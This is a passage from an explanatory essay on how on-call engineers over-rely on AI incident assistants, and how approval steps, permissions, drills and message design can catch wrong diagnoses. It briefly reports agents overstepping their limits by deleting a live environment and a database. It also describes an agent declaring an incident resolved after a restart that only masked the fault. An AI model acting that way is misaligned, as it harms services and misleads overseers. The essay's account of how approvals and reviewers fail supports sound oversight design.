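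Across all the meals, the forcing designs did not improve accuracy (57% against 56%). The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with a forcing design, and this loss cancelled the gain on wrong suggestions. With a weaker AI, the gain would be larger than the loss. If the same rates held for an AI that was right 46% of the time, like the best agents on OpenRCA in August 2026, people would be right in 37% of cases with immediate advice and 45% with a forcing design. They would also be right in 45% of cases with no AI, so forcing would prevent the poor advice from lowering accuracy, but the advice would still not improve it.

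People rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also handled wrong suggestions best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose a design by asking its engineers which one they prefer could easily pick a less effective one.

Buçinca and colleagues' data only partly support their conclusion that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thought. When the suggestion was wrong, forcing raised the share of the time those people found the right ingredient from 8% to 29%, and everyone else improved almost as much, from 9% to 26%. A gap appeared only for the complete answer, which included the best replacement. The first group improved from 2% to 11% on that measure, while the other group's rise from 3% to 6% could be chance. The people who enjoy demanding thought were also the only ones who liked the forcing designs less.

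A prompt can also come after the advice. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people a language model's plans and drafts for writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, which the draft repeated. One group had to choose a step in the plan and identify an assumption behind it. Another had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

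Identifying an assumption reduced overreliance most and did not increase mental load. Doing both exercises may have been no better, or even worse. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, so their preferences were again a poor guide to what worked. Unlike in 2021, the most effective prompt was not the most burdensome, and the choice of prompt affected overreliance more than people's thinking styles did. Dana might be asked what the diagnosis assumes about the servers without release 412. The answer is that they are healthy, which she could check. But the participants had about an hour for their tasks and no failing service to repair.

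### Explanations that are quick to check

An explanation helps people catch an error only if checking it is easier than doing the task themselves. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this idea with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI picked the correct exit 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted, and when the AI was wrong, that route went through a wall.

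On small and medium mazes, highlighting the route to the AI's suggested exit made no detectable difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest mazes, where finding the exit unaided was slow, it reduced this overreliance. Writing the route out as directions ("left, up, right") was no better than giving no explanation, because people had to trace the route themselves. Paying people 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze also reduced overreliance, which suggests that they had been weighing the effort of checking against the benefit.

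In a small follow-up, the suggested route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit. But a system that can mark its own mistake could withhold the suggestion instead, so the marking is less useful than this result suggests.

A language model's explanation is more like the written route than the highlighted one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person saw an answer from an invented model called Theta, with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources.

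| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

People agreed with bare wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people agree more whether the answer was right or wrong. Links helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, although people opened a link only about a quarter of the time. When a wrong answer had no explanation, they spent 1.39 minutes on the question if they had links and 0.89 minutes if they didn't.

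Links also made people more confident in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong, so links may reassure people who never open them. The sources in this experiment were mostly accurate, but at Amazon the source was out of date, and opening a link to it might have made the engineer more certain of the mistake.

Whether to add an explanation to the links depends on how often the AI is right. In this experiment, the explanation raised people's accuracy by 6.5 percentage points when Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when Theta was wrong. The break-even point is a Theta accuracy of 8.7 / (6.5 + 8.7), or about 57%. Below that, links alone would have produced more correct answers. The threshold is rough because the differences are small, but many incident assistants fall below it on public benchmarks.

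The maze and Theta experiments seem to disagree about explanations, probably because some explanations are harder to check than others. People followed Theta's answers less when the explanations contradicted them. For example, one answer was that over two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Anyone who does the division can see the mistake. Dana's note contains no such contradiction, because its times are correct and only its conclusion is wrong. The annotations in the nurse experiment did not prevent errors either.

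### Confidence levels and rival causes

Dana could use a confidence level to decide which diagnoses to check most carefully. In one of their comparison designs, Buçinca and colleagues added the line "The AI is X % confident in its suggestion" to an explanation whenever the AI was unsure. This did no better than the explanation alone. Accuracy cues did help the AI-trained physicians in the later trial, perhaps because they had learned to use such cues in training.

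Tests with language models have also had mixed results. Kim and colleagues cite several tests in which some ways of expressing uncertainty reduced overreliance and others did not. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) write in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that it is still difficult to reliably compute a language model's uncertainty. Since there is little evidence that incident assistants are well calibrated, a confidence figure of 92% beside "release 412" could do more harm than no figure.

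Listing rival causes gives people something specific to compare. Ghosh and colleagues cite experiments in which explaining why an AI chose one option over a plausible alternative reduced overreliance. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a version that shows alternatives only when the AI's confidence is low. This saves reading but depends on the confidence being accurate.

A list of rival hypotheses is much less useful if it omits the true cause. In the simulations by Riddell and colleagues, the second and third hypotheses seldom added the true cause to the list. A rival also needs to predict something different from the main hypothesis. "The database has run out of connections" would be a good rival for Dana, because it predicts that servers without release 412 will fail too. "There is a bug in the payment code" would add little, because the bug might be in release 412.

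### Letting people see the aid fail

Warning people that an aid can be wrong is easy but has only a weak effect. Everyone in the space-capsule experiments received such a warning, and many still followed a wrong diagnosis. Seeing the aid fail has a stronger effect.

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues tested 88 engineering students with the aid that carried out repairs. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. Everyone then received five or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one. Two of the 44 students who had already seen a wrong diagnosis followed this one (4.5%), compared with nine of the other 44 (20%). Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of just under 0.05, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

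In the longer sessions, students who had seen the aid fail early slowly regained trust in it as it kept being right, but they still opened 97% of the readings needed to check it, compared with 92% for students who had not seen a failure. These sessions lasted only about two hours, though, and an engineer who saw one bad diagnosis in training might have forgotten it after six quiet months.

Seeing an aid fail in training also helped people only with the kind of failure they had seen. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 23 students on a similar simulator. For about half, the aid failed to announce two of the ten faults during training. The rest were only warned that it could fail. When the aid later missed a fault, 80% of the students who had only been warned missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training.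 But when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of all the students followed it, with little difference between the two groups.

Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite kind of training. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look harder for faults that the aid had missed. A team that wants to prevent both commission and omission errors therefore has to show its engineers both kinds of failure. Dana's team could use one saved incident in which the assistant identifies the wrong release as the cause and another in which its note leaves out the failing refunds.

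After missing one fault during the test, the students who had only been warned did almost as well as the others on the next fault. On a live service, engineers would have to go through an outage to learn the same lesson.

Parasuraman and Manzey wrote in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The later result supports the claim that the right kind of training can make errors less common, but not that it can prevent them entirely, since two students who had already seen a wrong diagnosis still followed another. There appears to be no equivalent experiment with language models and on-call engineers.

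### One message, written two ways

Here is a version of the note that Dana receives at 3:12, with a command added:

> Cause: release 412 of the payment service. Errors began at 3:02, four minutes after the release started.
>
> Run: rollback payments 412

A version based on these experiments would be longer:

> Checkout errors have been above 5% since 3:02. Possible cause: release 412 of the payment service, which started at 2:58.
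>
> Evidence: error chart (live), release log (14 minutes old), similar incident (14 months old), payments runbook (last edited two years ago).
>
> This diagnosis is wrong if servers without release 412 are failing just as often.
>
> Quick test, about 20 seconds, changes nothing: open the chart of errors with and without release 412. Are the two lines the same or different?
>
> If they are different: rollback payments 412

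Each item of evidence is a link. Dana opens the chart, sees two overlapping lines and knows that release 412 is probably not the cause. She still has to find the database problem, because the message only helps her reject the wrong answer.

| Change | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Links to the evidence | Kim and colleagues found less agreement with wrong answers when links came without an explanation |
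| Age of each source | Untested |
| One observation that would disprove the diagnosis | Indirect: Ghosh and colleagues had people identify an assumption themselves |
| A quick test | Vasconcelos and colleagues found that easy checks reduced overreliance on hard mazes |
| A question about the result | Untested |
| The command at the end | Mixed |

The age of a source matters because engineers often put other work ahead of updating documents. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) describes a team of eight on-call engineers who gave live problems priority over updating documentation after incidents, which their company expected but did not enforce. Age is only a rough clue, though, because a two-year-old page may still be right, and someone may have edited a page yesterday without correcting the paragraph that is wrong.

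The question about the two lines is there because people can look at evidence without taking it in. In the second capsule experiment, five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed. Three of those five then reported a normal nitrogen flow, as the wrong diagnosis implied, although their screens had shown a much lower one. Answering "same" or "different" might make Dana compare the lines carefully, but she could also tap an answer without thinking.

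The evidence for putting the command last comes from an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, which Manzey and colleagues describe. Pilots dealt with ice forming on a simulated aircraft. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended a response. When the aids were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and worst with the aid that recommended a response. The first capsule experiment found no such difference between its aids, so putting the command last is a sensible precaution that may make no difference.

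The new message also introduces a weakness, because the assistant chooses the test. If it suggested checking whether the errors began after the release, Dana would get the expected result and approve the rollback with more confidence. Her team could reduce this risk by deciding in the daytime which tests the assistant should offer for common causes, such as a bad release or a full database.

### What a tired engineer can manage

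No experiment appears to have tested any of these measures on people who were short of sleep or had just woken up. Some experiments have involved time pressure, including Sarter and Schroeder's with pilots. In the two experiments mentioned at the start, an aid reduced the harm from hurrying only when its advice came after the person's own assessment. Asking for a judgement first is therefore the measure with the best evidence for people in a hurry.

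The cost-benefit account that Vasconcelos and colleagues propose suggests how fatigue might affect checking. If tiredness makes every check seem to take more effort, a 20-second test should be more useful at night than by day, while a demand for extra thought is more likely to produce a careless answer. The Berlin students kept checking after 20 hours awake, but they needed only one click to see each reading. These predictions about fatigue are inferred from experiments in which rested people solved mazes, so a team should test them before relying on them.

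Dana trains with failures in advance, so the training adds no work at 3:12. Following links and running a quick test take a little effort. Identifying assumptions or comparing several causes takes a lot, and would suit a colleague who is already awake, or Sam during a quiet hour of a long outage.

Dana's team could use the time she already spends waiting for her assistant to make it easier for her to judge the problem before reading its note. If the assistant needs two minutes to gather its findings, as Google's can, her screen could meanwhile show the live charts for payments, refunds and the database, with one question about which looks worst and "don't know" as an allowed answer. If the note is ready sooner, holding it back for two minutes would lose less than one order when 5% of 400 hourly checkouts are failing. When checkout has stopped completely, the same delay would lose about 13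 orders, so the team should skip it.

A groggy first judgement may be wrong, and Dana might then stick to it. Frech and colleagues found no sign of this with numbers people chose themselves, but the officers woken for the simulated attack struggled to give up a plan.

The least tiring option is for software to do the checking. The assistant could compare the two groups of servers itself and drop release 412 from the note when they fail equally often. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), a study of AI models that review code, found that checking each claim from another tool in a separate step raised one model's accuracy by 12 percentage points when the claims were false assurances. The gain for a second model was smaller and uncertain. An automatic check would remove some wrong diagnoses before Dana woke up, but it might also make her less inclined to question the diagnoses that passed,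 so the note should still include the chart.

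## Approval steps, permissions, staffing and practice

Even if the assistant words its note well, Dana's company still has to decide what it may do without her. Microsoft, AWS and Google all use approval steps for risky changes. These steps protect less than they seem to, because people who answer many requests approve nearly all of them, including dangerous ones that researchers planted.

### What three assistants may do

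Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent has two main modes. In Review mode, it proposes a change to the customer's cloud systems and waits for someone to press Approve or Deny. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports it afterwards. Microsoft's *Run modes* recommends Review for production incidents. In June 2026, however, new incident response plans started in Autonomous mode, which overrode the agent-wide default of Review. A team that checked only the agent-wide setting could have expected to approve changes that the agent then made without approval.

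Review mode also covers only changes to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The agent can still send emails and post to a team's chat without approval, and the Meta incident began with an unapproved post.

AWS Ops Agent, formerly DevOps Agent, asks for approval of every change. AWS says it shows the exact operation, the target and the steps for undoing it. According to AWS's *What's new*, the agent has been able to make changes since 25 August 2026. The feature is off by default, and the records identify who approved each action.

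Google's AI Operator asks for human approval only for critical operations, and it can't run scripts directly. Papapanagiotou and colleagues explain that it sends each request to a separate control system, Actus. Actus does a trial run that changes nothing, checks that the action relates to an open incident and looks for other actions under way. If the risk looks high, Actus requires a person's consent for an action that would otherwise be automatic. Engineers can also pause all the agents' actions with a "red button".

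| | Azure SRE Agent | AWS Ops Agent | Google's AI Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does unasked | Reads data, sends messages; makes changes in Autonomous mode | Reads data | Reads data, fixes minor incidents |
| Needs consent | Changes to Azure in Review mode | Every change | Critical operations, and actions that Actus considers risky |
| Cannot do | Delete resources, use the store of passwords and keys, change locked resources | Delete resources, loosen the limits on its own permissions | Bypass Actus |

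Such limits can also block the right fix. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested the AWS agent on two deliberate faults. Takayama first removed a firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent wrote a repair plan but could not carry it out, because AWS's list of supported actions did not include the necessary operation. The second was a network fault, and the agent asked for approval, added a route and restored the service. A team should find out in the daytime which repairs its assistant can't make.

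### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These requests come from coding work, and no maker of an incident assistant appears to have published a comparable figure.

The approval rate alone is a poor measure of how carefully engineers check requests. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 requests, 30 of them bad, and two engineers each review them all and approve 97%. The careful engineer rejects exactly the 30 bad requests, while the careless one rejects 30 at random and stops about one bad request.

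Anthropic suspects that many users approve permission requests by reflex, partly because users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This evidence is weak, since people can dislike a plan that contains no mistake. Anthropic got better evidence from an experiment, in which it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

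The testers were not risking their own projects, so engineers looking after a real service would probably be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was announcing a feature that replaces most of these requests with an automated reviewer. But even if engineers refused four times as often as the testers, they would still approve nearly half of the dangerous commands.

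People did better in an experiment with fewer and simpler requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied people without professional software backgrounds who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as spending money or sending messages. When the agent asked about every action, they approved 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond their instructions (40%) and blocked the rest. Fewer requests and plain descriptions may have helped, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

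A person can also read a request carefully without learning what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 31 reports, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. Approving "python3 setup.py", for example, lets the agent run whatever code that script contains.

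In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, as Grigorev did before he lost his database. Anthropic says that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users give the agent more freedom. If engineers can switch off an approval step, it may therefore be off when the company needs it.

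### Telling good proposals from careless consent

A team can test its approvals by planting wrong proposals among the real ones, much as airports insert images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff inspect. Approving a planted proposal must do nothing except tell the engineer that it was a test. Planted proposals belong in drills and minor daytime alerts, because during a real outage they would waste time and might make the engineer distrust a correct proposal.

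The team needs to know how many planted errors its engineers reject and how many sound proposals they approve, because an engineer who rejects everything would catch every planted error but make the assistant useless. Some planted errors should be plausible, unlike the clearly dangerous command that Anthropic's testers saw. For example, "rollback payments 412" is an ordinary command that is wrong for Dana's incident.

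Small tests give only rough estimates. If a team plants 20 wrong proposals and its engineers reject 16, the 95% interval for their true rejection rate runs from about 56% to 94%. That is still precise enough to distinguish this team from one that rejects two of the 20.

Reviewing approvals later doesn't require deceiving engineers. Once a month, a colleague could look at 20 approved proposals, using only the evidence available at the time and without knowing how the incident ended, and decide whether to approve each one. If the colleague agrees with nearly all of them, the proposals were probably good. But the review can't show whether the original engineer checked them, because a reviewer would also agree with someone who approves everything, as long as the assistant is right. Planted errors expose that person, so the two methods work best together.

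Teams should do at least one of these before following Microsoft's advice on when to stop requiring approval. Microsoft suggests using Review mode for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous for the patterns that people consistently approve. If engineers have been approving without looking, the switch removes the approval step because nobody was using it properly. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners, surveyed another 115 and concluded that permission systems should not treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, since they may reflect fatigue.

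Four weeks may also be too short, since even 20 correct results in a row are still consistent with an error rate of almost 14%. The team should count how many proposals were correct, because approvals alone are even weaker evidence of accuracy.

### Asking about every change, or only some

There is a good case for asking about every change. The best agents on OpenRCA in August 2026 were wrong more than half the time, and an engineer may know things that no tool records, such as that a colleague is halfway through moving the database. Regular requests also keep her informed of what has changed, which she will need to know if the assistant gets stuck. The judgement that an action is small and reversible can also be wrong, as Grigorev found.

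The case for letting the assistant act alone is strongest for actions like restarting one of Dana's 20 payment servers. Suppose a restart takes 30 seconds, the assistant does 20 a month, and half of them are pointless. The pointless restarts reduce the shop's payment capacity by 5% for a total of five minutes a month. To prevent them, Dana might have to get up as many as 20 times a month and judge each request while groggy. Some of her decisions would be wrong, and the lost sleep would affect her work the next day.

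Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. Among coding sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer contained a harmful action that was as serious as production damage and that the user had not explicitly requested. But users chose their own settings, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

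The case for autonomy is stronger for restarts and similar actions. Its weak point is the hope that people will judge the remaining requests well when there are fewer of them. Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command more often when they had seen fewer requests, but five out of six still approved it early in a session. A company that saves human attention for serious actions therefore still needs other protection for them.

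*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common compromise: sorting actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do, then blocking some, allowing others and asking a person about the rest. This only works if the team is willing to block or allow some actions without asking. Another group in Yan's experiment set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They received fewer approval requests than the group that was asked about everything, but 60% of the unrequested actions still went ahead, most of them after someone approved them. When an on-call team chooses "ask", the decision often falls to an engineer who has just woken up.

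### Five actions sorted by risk

Dana's team could sort its common actions in the daytime by how easily it can undo them, how many customers a mistake would affect and how long the decision can wait:

| Action | Can the team undo it? | Customers affected by a mistake | Time to decide | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one of 20 payment servers | The server returns in about 30 seconds | About 5%, briefly | Minutes | The assistant, up to three times an hour |
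| Add payment servers | Yes, in minutes | Possibly everyone, if the database is nearly full | Minutes | The assistant, if the database has spare connections |
| Roll back release 412 | Yes, but not the double charges in the meantime | Anyone who pays | 30 minutes, while failures stay near 5% | Dana and someone who is awake |
| Switch to the standby database | Slowly, and recent orders may be lost | Everyone | Minutes if checkout has stopped, otherwise longer | Dana and someone who is awake |
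| Delete a database | Only from a backup, perhaps in a day | Everyone | Almost always until morning | Two people in the daytime, never the assistant |

Being easy to reverse doesn't make an action safe. The team can remove newly added payment servers in minutes, but each one opens its own connections to the database. In Dana's incident, those connections have already run out, so adding servers would worsen the shortage. The assistant can check for spare connections before it acts, and a fixed rule in the software is more reliable here than Dana's memory at 3:12.

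The limit of three restarts an hour addresses a different problem, which is that an assistant that keeps restarting servers because the errors continue could gradually take down the whole service, even though one restart does little harm. Google similarly limits how often its agents can act and uses automatic cut-offs to stop loops.

When a decision is both urgent and hard to reverse, the team should first look for a reversible action that gains time. If the database's disk is about to fill up, for example, they could stop the nightly reporting job and leave deleting old records until people are awake, even if deletion looks like the quickest fix.

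An action's risk also depends on circumstances. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that taking a group of servers out of service might be low-risk normally but high-risk at peak times, so Google's assessment considers releases in progress, other incidents and the time of day. A team could also consider how long its on-call engineer has been awake, and postpone more decisions if the engineer has been up for 20 hours.

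### Limits that still work after a bad approval

Narrow permissions limit what a mistaken approval can do. According to the AWS guide that Takayama quotes, the AWS agent gets temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation on the approved resources, and it does not delete resources even if an engineer approves. Google does not let its agents use their developers' standing access. Kiro, however, had an engineer's broad permissions when it deleted a live environment at AWS.

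Microsoft's agent starts with read-only permission, and a team can give it more for one resource, a group of resources or a whole account. If the agent lacks permission for a command, it can offer to run it with the engineer's permissions instead. Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* explains that the Approve button then changes to "Grant permissions". An engineer who has just woken up could remove the limit with one click, where she usually clicks Approve. Only administrators can press either button, so a company also has to choose between making every on-call engineer an administrator and sometimes waking a second person.

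A staged change starts on a small part of the system. Dana could roll back release 412 on one server and compare it with the rest, but at night she would have too little traffic to learn much. With 400 checkout attempts an hour spread across 20 servers, each server gets 20. If 5% of attempts are failing, she needs about 59 successes in a row to be reasonably confident that the rollback has helped, because a run that long would happen less than 5% of the time if nothing had changed. Reaching 59 attempts would take three hours on one server, or 18 minutes on half the servers. Software that places test orders every few seconds would be much quicker, provided the test orders fail in the same way as real ones.

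Staging the rollback limits the damage even when Dana learns little from it. If the rollback brings back double charges on one server, they affect about one customer in 20.

Automatic undo reverses a change that makes things worse or fails to help within a set time. It is hard to choose what to measure and for how long. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a payment service whose memory use keeps growing after a release. Restarting the service shortens response times for a while but doesn't fix the fault, so they count it as recovered only when it meets its targets again and the backlog has cleared.

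In Microsoft's example of its agent handling a 3:47 a.m. page, the incident is closed too soon by this standard. Memory use on a service has been climbing for two hours and has reached 94%. The agent notes that a restart fixed a similar problem before, someone approves another restart, memory use drops to 42%, and the agent reports the incident as resolved. A restart would lower memory use whatever the cause, so the drop doesn't show that the underlying problem is fixed. If memory use takes another two hours to climb back, the agent will wake the same engineer again at about 6 a.m.

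Dana's rollback would also appear to work for a few minutes, so an undo rule that checked only the first five minutes would leave the wrong fix in place.

### A second approver

A second approver helps only if that person notices mistakes the first one misses. Suppose two people each refuse a dangerous command 13.6% of the time, as Anthropic's testers did, and judge independently. At least one of them would refuse it about 25% of the time. In practice they would probably do worse, because the second person often knows that a colleague has already approved. The second person should look at the charts before hearing what the first approver thinks.

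Software can be a better second approver than a person for some mistakes. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six of the 116 that the software let through, so both together would have stopped 943, or just under 90%. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the software's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116, so people and software seem to have trouble with some of the same commands.

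Such a reviewer looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or outside the user's own systems. It may approve an ordinary rollback proposed for the wrong reason, so a human colleague is still useful for judging the diagnosis. Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's actions when they involve high-stakes changes to production systems.

Staffing determines whether such a colleague is available. Without an office in another time zone, Dana's shop would have to pay somebody to stay awake, which makes little sense for a few approvals a week. It could instead postpone risky actions until morning and keep one colleague on standby for nights when checkout stops completely. That colleague would be groggy too, but would not have spent the past half hour becoming attached to a diagnosis.

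The approval request should also let people refuse either a single action or the whole approach, a distinction that Salerno and colleagues recommend. If Dana refuses to restart payment server 4, the assistant might propose restarting server 5. She needs a way to tell it that the fault is not in the payment service, so that she does not have to keep refusing variations of the same idea until she gives in.

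### Bainbridge's argument about practice

All these measures assume that the engineer can still work out what is wrong when the assistant can't. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes this less likely. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, where computers had taken over much of the routine control.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. Operators then mostly watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires practised skill and a good idea of what the system is doing, both of which operators used to get from the routine work that is now automated. When they have to step in, something unusual has usually gone wrong, so they need more skill than before despite having had less practice.

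Bainbridge also saw a problem with asking people to supervise a machine that was installed because it does the job better than they do. If the computer decides faster and uses more information than a person can follow, the person can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Dana is in a similar position when the assistant searches thousands of log lines and gives her two sentences.

The most reliable automation may require the most training, because people so rarely have to intervene. An assistant that handles 99% of incidents leaves its engineers far less practice than one that handles half. The effects of this lack of practice may also appear late, since the first people to supervise a new system learned the work by hand. Dana's team might do well for several years, then struggle once most of its engineers have never diagnosed an outage without AI.

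Great Circle applies the argument to on-call work and separates two kinds of loss. After handing over a system's upkeep, engineers lose track of its current state within weeks or months. They lose the habit of methodical troubleshooting more slowly. A written summary from the assistant can help with the first loss but not much with the second.

Google takes nearly the opposite view. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it counterproductive to preserve manual skills artificially when the work has outgrown them, and want engineers to design safety limits and evaluate agents instead. This is reasonable for typing restart commands but less convincing for diagnosis, because AI Operator hands an incident to a person when it cannot find the cause or when the situation falls outside its limits. Actus likewise asks for consent when the risk is unusually high. Google's engineers will therefore get the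 hardest cases, as Bainbridge predicted. AI Operator passes on its full investigation, which saves them from starting again but may lead them to repeat its mistakes.

### Measured loss of skill

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a study of four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to help spot growths. They compared only examinations done without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the system was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is about 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

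All the doctors were experienced, so the result is a reason to doubt that veterans keep their skills automatically. But the study was observational, and other things, such as the patients or the workload, may have changed over the same months. Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may have kept their skills but looked less hard because they were used to the software pointing things out. In that case they might recover quickly once they noticed, but the study did not test this.

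The effect could be larger in on-call work because an engineer might go months without diagnosing a serious outage unaided, while the doctors did many examinations and still worked without AI on some days. It could also be smaller, because an engineer can follow a written method, while finding a growth on a video depends on constant visual attention. No one appears to have measured whether on-call engineers become worse at unaided diagnosis after their team adopts an assistant.

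Some skills may never develop. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which students with coding agents completed more of their initial tasks but understood the code less well. A new engineer who starts on a team with an assistant could have the same problem. Comparing her performance before and after the assistant was introduced would not reveal it, because she has always worked there with the assistant.

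### Drills without the assistant

Airlines deal with the same problem by retraining pilots regularly. The consultancy Great Circle recommends similar training for engineers, including occasional manual releases at quiet times and drills that simulate an outage of the AI tools. There appears to be no experiment on how often engineers need such training or how much it helps in real incidents.

Bainbridge argued for teaching general strategies over fixed responses to known faults, because nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. For Dana's team, that would mean drills in which engineers practise comparing healthy and failing servers, or finding what two broken services share. Each drill would use a different incident, since repeating last year's database outage would mainly teach people how to fix that outage.

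The team could also practise on real work by hiding the assistant's diagnosis for one in every ten minor daytime alerts until the engineer has written down her own. This takes a few minutes when little is at stake, gives her regular unaided practice and shows how often she and the assistant are each right. With 20 such alerts a month, the whole team would get only about two comparisons a month, so it would need a year or more to see any trend. A few drills with the assistant switched off would give the engineers more practice, and at least one should start with a phone call at night.
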